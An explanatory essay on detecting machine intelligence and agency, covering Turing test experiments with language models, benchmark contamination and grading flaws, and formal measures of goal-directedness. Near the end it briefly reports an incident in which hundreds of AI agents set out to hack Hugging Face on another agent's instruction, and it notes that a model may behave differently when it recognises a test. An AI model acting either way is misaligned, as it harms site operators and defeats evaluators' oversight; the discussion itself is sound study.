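Turing proposed an imitation game instead, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which witness is which.

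In effect, Turing treated passing the game as good evidence of thinking but not as a necessary condition for it, and he did not offer the game as a definition. He pointed out that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose. A man who tried to pass for a machine would also lose, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, yet he can certainly think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play well.

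### Playing the game with language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment whose first results came out in March 2025. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the conversations with the human and the machine side by side and had five minutes to decide which witness was human. The software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine.

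Jones and Bergen told each language model in its prompt that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included the rules, recent news and things the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. In some games, they added a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose it after trying five prompts on seven models.

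They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. If interrogators couldn't spot even ELIZA, their failure to spot a newer model might only mean that they were guessing. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
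| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that interrogators can't tell from a person should win about half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual person.

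Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and games that always lasted 15 minutes, in case five minutes had been too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMA won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own persona prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but only 2 of the 23 assessments that used this clue were correct.

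Segersven and Henttonen count the model as passing because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This rule makes a test easier to pass when the study has fewer judges. With only 36 verdicts, the result is compatible with judges who pick the human about two times in three. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is stronger because it comes from 254 games and the model did significantly better than chance.

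### What the game measures

Adding a persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, but presumably did not double the model's intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. This supports the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but such a large effect from the prompt still makes the success rate a poor measure of intelligence.

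The result for GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. Without a persona, it won about as often as ELIZA, though hardly anyone thinks the two are equally intelligent. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They cited the witness's writing style more often than any other reason for their verdicts. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something, so a machine has to hide much of what it knows to pass as human.

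Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how well a machine matches the interrogator's idea of a human. But they don't think tricks of style fully explain the results, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. ELIZA couldn't do this, and a stored table of replies would be impossibly large. Staying in character with a stranger who can say anything takes considerable ability, so passing is some evidence of intelligence on most definitions. A higher win rate, such as 73% instead of 56%, is much weaker evidence of greater intelligence.

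Whether an AI system passes also depends on who judges it. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, describing pictures and estimating colours. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), human judges had some trouble telling the two apart, but simple machine-learning programs did far better by detecting differences that the human judges missed.

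Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, builds the choice of judges into a formula and treats the Turing test as a special case of it. A machine receives genuine examples of something, such as human conversation, and has to produce more of the same. It passes if

$$\sup_{f \in F}\left|\,\sigma(\{f(x) : x \in S\}) - \sigma(\{f(x') : x' \in \widehat{S}\})\,\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

- $S$ is the set of genuine examples, and $\widehat{S}$ is the set that the machine produces.
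- $F$ is the chosen group of judges, and $f(x)$ is the score from 0 to 1 that judge $f$ gives to example $x$.
- $\sigma$ combines a judge's scores into one number, for instance by averaging them.
- The symbol $\sup$ picks out the largest difference that any judge in the group finds.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as a pass.

If we add one sharper judge to $F$, a machine that passed yesterday may fail today without having changed at all.

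### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose that 70% of intelligent systems and 20% of unintelligent ones pass a certain test. You are about to test a machine, and you think it is equally likely to be intelligent or not. Imagine 200 such machines, 100 of each kind. Seventy of the intelligent ones pass and so do 20 of the others, so 70 of the 90 machines that pass are intelligent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

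$$P(\text{intelligent} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 78\%.$$

If the machine fails, the probability that it is intelligent drops to 30/110, or 27%, because 30 intelligent and 80 unintelligent machines fail.

How likely you should think it is that a machine that passes is intelligent depends heavily on your estimate before the test. If you think only one machine in a hundred is intelligent, a pass on the same test raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. Feser thinks algorithms could never produce real intelligence, so he in effect starts from zero, and no number of passes can change that. People can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a machine is intelligent.

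We also can't easily find out how often unintelligent systems pass. Doctors can estimate a blood test's rate of false alarms by comparing its results with those of a more reliable method, such as a biopsy. We have no such method for intelligence. Almost everyone agrees that ELIZA isn't intelligent, but we can't infer from its 23% win rate how often an unintelligent language model would win.

If the machine passes a second test with the same pass rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the probability rises from 78% to 92%. But another Turing test with the same persona and similar interrogators would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of test, as Chen and colleagues do with their three tiers of evidence, because using slang may fool people in conversation but doesn't help in a mathematics olympiad.

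### Failing because of a different kind of mind

The 70% in the example might be reasonable for machines trained on human conversation, but it would be much too high for an intelligence very unlike ours. Suppose that only 5% of such intelligences pass, along with 1% of equally strange systems that aren't intelligent. Out of 100 of each, 95 intelligent and 99 unintelligent systems fail. If we start with a 50% probability that a system is intelligent, a failure lowers it only to 49%. A pass, though rare, would raise it to 83%.

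Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, says that failing the Turing test proves nothing and that only passing is relevant. This is nearly true of the strange systems, but too strong as a general rule. If a language model can't hold a sensible conversation even with the right persona and plenty of time, that is evidence against its intelligence, because its developers trained it to converse.

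Sifakis proposes a broader test that doesn't need conversation. It asks whether one system can replace another at a task in a given setting. System $S_1$ can replace system $S_2$ if it succeeds in every case in which $S_2$ succeeds:

$$\forall t:\; P(t, S_2) \Rightarrow P(t, S_1),$$

where $t$ is a case and $P(t, S)$ means that system $S$ meets the criterion for success in that case. For example, we can ask whether a self-driving car could replace a human driver on a particular road network. The formula covers every case, but testers can try only some of them. A single crash in conditions that a human driver handles safely shows that the car fails the test, while a thousand safe trips don't prove that it passes. And if the task is one that humans do, an intelligence with quite different abilities can still fail.

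In his post for Capitol Technology University, Pittman objects that Turing's game assumes machine and human intelligence can differ only in degree. He says synthetic intelligence will certainly differ in kind, and may not take a form in which we are used to finding intelligence.

The game doesn't need this assumption. The interrogator only has to say which witness is human, and the verdict doesn't depend on how the answers were produced. GPT-4.5 won even though a language model presumably works very differently from a psychology student. Pittman is right that the game could miss many other kinds of intelligence, because it can only detect one that talks like a person. Turing raised this objection himself, and it only gives us reason to doubt the result when a machine fails.

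A machine can also fail the Turing test by outperforming humans. If it instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers, the judge would know it was not human, although nobody would call this a defect in its intelligence. Ng thinks the test works best for machines at or below the human level.

### When the machine knows more than the tester

Pittman also objects that a test is limited by its makers' intelligence and can detect only intelligence they are able to perceive. Chess is a counterexample, because someone who barely knows the rules can watch who wins and learn that a program plays better than any grandmaster. The objection is stronger when a person has to judge whether an answer is right.

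*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. World experts supplied the problems, often by changing the conditions in a calculation they had already published. A typical problem would take an expert in the exact speciality up to a day, and other physicists much longer. Each problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess. With access to the web and programming tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each on average.

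At first, Chandra and colleagues thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, it was clear that Astra's answers were right.

The experts' mistakes made correct answers look wrong for a while, as we would expect from Pittman's objection. But the experts could recognise the better answer once somebody asked them to look again. A test can therefore detect ability beyond what its makers showed when they wrote it.

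The experts looked again because Astra disagreed with them, so a mistake shared by Astra and an expert would probably have counted as correct. The test also can't measure how far Astra's ability extends beyond these problems, because Astra solved nearly all of them. Ng similarly argues that a judge whose margin of error is larger than a machine's can't verify how good the machine is.

Pittman's objection is much harder to answer for a choice of research problem than for a calculation, because the better answer is much harder to recognise. Chandra and colleagues report from experience that AI systems lack physicists' taste in problems and concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. They may well be right. But if a machine had better taste than physicists do, physicists might mistake its choices for bad taste, and they would have no calculation to check.

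### Measuring the wrong thing

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was usually right only if he could see a questioner who knew the answer. These questioners unknowingly moved their heads slightly when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

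Hans, a horse, got sums right by reading people, which was an impressive ability. More sums of the same kind would not have revealed this, because he would have got those right too. Pfungst found out by varying whether the questioner knew the answer, which should make no difference to a horse that can add.

Psychologists would say the test had poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues review 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to examine this problem. They write that a model that does well on a valid benchmark of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but that a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or even misleading. They warn that weak links between tasks and what the tasks are supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific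 claims and misguided policy, so they call for better standards and provide a checklist for benchmark designers.

#### Questions the model has already seen

A language model can get help on a test if its training text includes the questions and their answers. Researchers call such a test contaminated. One widely used example is SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*). It consists of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check the result.

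OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and recommended in February 2026 that developers stop using it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. Its tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the actual fixes in training.

Some of the automatic tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. Because contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, nobody could say how far the best score, 80.9%, was from models' real ability. That score had risen by only six points in six months. The slowdown could have meant that models were reaching their limits, or only that faulty tests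 left little room for higher scores.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming, exposure to the problems, or both could explain such a rise, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

One remedy is to keep writing new questions. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark, will add dated problems from newly published research. This prevents a model from remembering the answers, at least for a while, but it can still remember much that helps. In Chandra and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, although many of them depend on detailed formulas from research papers. It had evidently memorised much of the literature. Whether that should count against it depends on the definition of intelligence. Hendrycks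 and colleagues count knowledge as one of their ten abilities, while Chollet would discount it.

#### Right answers by the wrong route

A model can also answer a new question correctly by using a shortcut that would fail on a slightly different one. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The best models got more than 95% right, but models sometimes gave a correct answer that their written reasoning did not support. They may have used a shortcut, or reasoned soundly but written down something else, and a grader who looks only at final answers can't tell which.

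Pfungst's method works here too. The tester changes a detail of the question and checks that the answer changes if the detail matters and stays the same if it doesn't. In one problem from Chandra and colleagues' study, for instance, models had to adapt a published calculation for five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Two weaker models copied published formulas that hold only in five dimensions.

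#### Wrong marks for right answers

The format of a test can also make a capable system fail. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, where $P$ is a weight. The official answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the automatic grader compared their form and gave the model zero.

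The physicists classified 308 reported errors across the six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the questions or the official solutions, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after physicists removed 86 flawed questions from the original 202. Removing the questions is enough to explain the whole rise, since 47% of 202 is about 95 right answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116. Broken questions should not count as failures, but the physicists looked for flaws only in questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so they would have missed any broken question that it had happened to get "right".

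Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, is more convincing because the physicists repaired flawed questions where they could and removed only one. The same model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

All these problems can arise even if a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, but a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

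### What a detection claim should report

When instructed to play a slang-using young introvert, GPT-4.5 convinced undergraduates and online workers that it was the human in 185 of 254 five-minute games. Without those instructions, it won only 50 of 141 games, and ELIZA, a very simple program, won 31 of 133. The claim that "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" leaves out most of what readers need to judge it, including how much the result depended on the prompt and how often a very simple program succeeds.

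A report that uses this result to support a claim about intelligence also has to state a definition and explain why passing is evidence that a system meets it. It should estimate how often systems that don't meet the definition would pass anyway, and explain the estimate. If the test has fixed questions, readers need to know whether the model could have seen them in training, which tools it had, and how many attempts it got. They also need to know whether anyone rechecked the answers marked right as carefully as those marked wrong. If a system fails, the report has to give some reason to think that an intelligent system of that kind would have passed.

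## Detecting intelligence unlike our own

The Turing test can miss an intelligence that doesn't talk like a person, so Pittman proposes in a post for Capitol Technology University that a detector should look for agency instead of human likeness. His model case is plants, which have neither language nor a brain. They share our world, and we can recognise some of what they do, such as growing towards light.

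People notice agency very easily, but in another post for Capitol Technology University, Pittman warns that what we perceive as agency may not be agency. He thinks this can happen even with our own actions. Most of us would say we intended to read this sentence, but we may have become aware of the intention only while reading it.

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed how little it takes to create the illusion in others. They showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly everyone else told a story about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from each other. In a sense the students detected real agency, but they attributed the animators' goals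 to the shapes, like someone who credits Jones with the grandmasters' chess moves.

### When to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. He thought we are justified in taking the intentional stance wherever it helps us to predict. It helps a great deal with a chess program but not with a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, thinks the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents too, and notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

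Fifty years before the film, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave students of animal behaviour the opposite advice, now called Morgan's canon, which is not to explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it learn and knew that it had first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

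An observer who follows Morgan will make fewer false positives and more false negatives than one who follows Dennett. Morgan's rule is also hard to apply to machines because it requires a scale from lower to higher abilities. We have a rough scale for animals, but it is unclear whether storing a million answers is a lower ability than working out ten. Dennett's advice doesn't require such a scale, but the observer must be able to tell whether assuming a goal improves the prediction or only makes the explanation more appealing.

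### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs and outputs and compare two kinds of explanation for it. A device model says directly how the system responds to each input. An agent model names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. If $b$ is the recorded behaviour, Bayes' theorem gives

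$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid b)}{P(\text{device} \mid b)} = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{device})} \times \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}.$$

Suppose you find an unfamiliar machine and think the odds that it is an agent rather than a device are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. You then watch it do something 20 times more likely under the agent model than under the device model. The new odds are $20 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 5$, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, and the same evidence would give them 20 to 1, or about 95%.

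The likelihood of the behaviour under the agent model is an average over every goal on a list. This makes it harder to explain the behaviour with a goal invented after the fact. If the list contains a thousand equally likely goals and only one fits the behaviour, that goal has a weight of only a thousandth in the average.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumes that the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in the next square. The agent explanation assumes that it is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more likely. The agent explanation was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation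 was more than 200 million times more likely.

When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither explanation predicted its moves well. This happened because the method assumes that one of the two must be right. The list of goals is a bigger problem for detecting an unfamiliar intelligence, because a triangle that was heading for something other than a balloon might well look like a device.

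The method also doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes a move without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its behavior well. For the same reason, Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply would probably count as an agent.

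### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't move if the pipe were wider. They use this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does.

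Their main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese will choose left once it has learned this, but a mouse that just has a habit of going right will still choose right.

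Another change can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice when we give it the cheese wherever it ends up, that would show it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

To use the method, a tester needs a list of variables, the ability to change both the variables and the rules that connect them, and a way to observe how the system's behaviour responds. The method produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents respond perfectly to every change. They also show that the method mistakenly treats a robot and the person it helps as a single agent if both have exactly the same goal, and that it can overlook an agent that can affect its own goal only through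 how another agent responds to it.

The hardest requirement to meet with an unfamiliar intelligence is that the system must find out about the change. We can tell a person that a lever now works backwards. If a plant or an unknown machine doesn't adjust, it may have no goal, but it may also have missed the change or need a year to adjust when we allowed a week, so success is much better evidence than failure, as with the Turing test.

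### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score rather than a yes or no. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log q(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

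- $U$ is the goal we are testing, written as a value for each outcome.
- $\pi$ is the system's actual way of behaving, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over that behaviour.
- $D$ is one of its decisions, $o_D$ is what it observes beforehand, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has.
- $q$ is a prediction that assumes the system achieves $U$ to a certain extent and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses whichever extent fits best.

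Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithm is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. For a coin toss it is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

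The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, which isn't quite the same as how strongly a system pursues it. In one simulation, players who did as well as possible scored 37.8 when the target was a single square, but only 18.9 when it was four squares wide. They pursued the wider target just as strongly, but more ways of playing would also have worked, so their success was weaker evidence of a goal.

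A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which goal we choose. If the goal is "do exactly what it does", any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum. The score may also be misleadingly low if the system cares about something we never thought to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that behaviour often fits several goals equally well. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Mice competing for the same cheese are even harder to interpret, because one may move away from it as a bluff. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The examples do show that a score is meaningless until we specify the goal, but we can test some of the alternatives. Offering the mouse a different piece of cheese, or feeding it first,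 would rule out at least one of the three explanations.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below a set temperature and off when it is above. The three methods give quite different results for it.

| Method | Result for a simple thermostat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Undecided | "Heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple and predict the same switching. |
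| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. |
| Kenton and colleagues, with its designers included | An agent | Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The maximum, 0.69 for each decision | The goal predicts every decision correctly. |

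Under the first method, the thermostat's behaviour gives almost no evidence either way, so someone who started at 20% would stay near 20%. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but the last result follows from applying their formula to a thermostat that always switches correctly.

A thermostat that learns how long the house takes to warm up is harder for Kenton and colleagues to exclude. If somebody installs a weaker boiler, the thermostat will start heating earlier, so it changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. But it would still fail if the boiler began to cool the house.

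Kenton and colleagues treat a machine trained by trial and error like the simple thermostat. They count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced different behaviour if the world had been different, but usually not the finished program, because it no longer changes. This is consistent, but it means that the training process, which they count as the agent, has already ended by the time we examine the machine.

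Two recent proposals set a minimum standard for agency that excludes the thermostat. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat fails because it only compares the current temperature with the setting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) divides systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rules, and only these systems can be agents. The paper puts ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both only switch on and off.

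The boundary between the upper two classes is less clear than it looks, because we can usually redescribe a changing rule as a fixed rule that consults a memory. For example, a chess player who changes tactics after a loss could be following the fixed rule "change tactics after a loss". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system adapts always depends on how we choose to describe it, as do where the system ends, whether it causes its own actions, and whether its goal is meaningful. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that one can interpret any system as having beliefs and goals, though the interpretation may be trivial.

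Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That seems too pessimistic, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet everyone who chooses the same frame gets the same speed. The thermostat's results differ because the methods measure different things, and anyone who repeats one of them with the same choices should get the same result. Whoever builds Pittman's detector therefore has to specify these choices as well as define "agency".

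### Separating goals from ability

A system that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may not be good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a system's result with the best it could do with its own abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result within its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

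Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is $2/3$. A model that measured less accurately could get a perfect score with shorter towers if it made full use of its skill.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities by testing them on each part of the task separately. Most of the early-2025 models they tested didn't fully use these abilities in the whole task. A common reason was that a model measured blocks carefully when that was its only job but took fewer measurements when it also had to build something. This could be a lack of motivation, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, but it might also be hard to combine skills that are easy on their own.

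Behaviour can also reveal that a system is drawn to something outside its task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model to steer through a maze to a target square. In some mazes they left a key but removed the door it opened. The model reached the target 98.9% of the time, yet it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Measuring only how well the official goal predicted its moves would have produced a very good score without revealing the model's attraction to the key.

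Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs to read the model's internal activity. From this they could recover a rough map of where the model and the target were, along with some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions mostly fitted this map, even when the map was wrong. Recovering the map is useful because a sensible action based on a false belief can look aimless from outside. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had designed the maze. With an unfamiliar intelligence, we might not know which parts of its activity were about the world.

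*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that there is also a theoretical limit to what we can predict from behaviour. Even if we assume a system acts on a model of the world, its past behaviour only narrows down what it will do in a new situation. Two systems that have always acted alike may still have different beliefs that have not yet affected their behaviour.

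### Teaching a plant

Biologists have tested whether plants, Pittman's model case, can learn. Their experiments are a good way to try detecting intelligence without a human standard, because the plants don't have to do anything a person would do.

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when touched or shaken. In 2014, the ecologist Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas from a height of about 15 cm, which did them no harm. The plants folded their leaves at first but soon stopped. Animals do something similar when they learn to ignore a harmless noise, which psychologists call habituation. Fatigue could also have stopped the response, so the researchers shook the plants, and the leaves folded again. After about a month without drops, the plants still mostly kept their leaves open when dropped again.

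The shaking test is not conclusive, because a strong shake might fold leaves that were too tired to respond to a gentle drop. The psychologist Robert Biegler argued in 2018 that the experiment did not provide enough evidence of habituation. The result after a month is harder to explain as tiredness, since the plants should have recovered by then. They had evidently changed in some lasting way, but whether that change counts as learning depends on how we define learning.

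In 2016, Gagliano and colleagues tested whether pea seedlings could learn a harder task, using wind to predict where light would appear. Each seedling grew in a Y-shaped maze. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light came on, in the same arm for one group and in the opposite arm for the other. When the researchers then turned on only the fan, 62% of the first group and 69% of the second grew into the arm where the fan predicted light. Untrained reactions to wind can't easily explain this, because one group had to grow towards the fan and the other away from it. Control seedlings without the fan all grew towards where they had last had light.

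In 2020, Kasey Markel repeated Gagliano and colleagues' experiment on associative learning in peas, using more plants and measuring them without knowing how each had been trained. The effect did not appear. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning. They may be right, but there won't be good evidence that peas learn by association until somebody gets the original result with blind measurement.

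The method was sound, although the result did not hold up. The researchers predicted a specific behaviour in advance, ruled out some simpler explanations, and described the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it. They did not need to imagine what it is like to be a pea. However, they based their idea of learning on animals, so they could still miss an intelligence that learned in a quite different way.

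The experiments also tested learning directly and did not depend on first deciding whether plants have agency. That makes them closer to Pittman's definition of intelligence than his proposed detector is, but even a clear success would have met only one of his three conditions.

### Intelligence without agency

A perfect detector of agency would also detect intelligence reliably only if all agents were intelligent and all intelligent systems were agents. Whether agency is sufficient for intelligence depends on how demanding the test for agency is. If a system counts as an agent whenever a goal predicts its behaviour well, the simple thermostat is an agent, and hardly anyone thinks it is intelligent. The test of Kenton and colleagues is more demanding, because a system has to adjust its behaviour when its actions have new effects. But Q-learning, the simple program that did about as well as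 people in the 2011 game, can do this while it is still training, and most people would want more than that before they called something intelligent.

Agency may not be necessary for intelligence either. Johnson says that Chen and colleagues accept that AI systems are becoming more autonomous but deny that this contributes to their intelligence. This seems right if autonomy means choosing your own goals or working without supervision. A mathematician who only works on problems that other people suggest is not less intelligent for it.

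Agency in the sense of pursuing a goal differs from autonomy, because the goal can come from someone else. Levine describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave them that goal. Someone could accept all of Chen and colleagues' claims about autonomy and still hold that solving a problem always means pursuing a solution. Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency.

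Pittman's own account gives a reason not to rely on agency alone to detect intelligence. He writes that intelligence alone doesn't provide the means to act. If agency has to supply those means, an intelligence could exist without agency, and his detector would miss it.

### When there is nothing to observe

In a later post, *Synthetic intelligence and its type of mind*, Pittman (2018) raises the possibility of a mind that produces no behaviour we can observe. We can see a mimosa shrink from a touch, but he wonders how we could know about a mind that showed no such response. He suggests that keeping a synthetic intelligence contained might let us find out, but he doesn't say how.

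We can miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place or at the wrong speed. A climbing plant seems to do nothing for an afternoon, but a film speeded up a thousand times shows it sweeping around until it finds a support. We would also miss a machine that expressed itself only through tiny changes in its electricity use, unless we happened to measure them.

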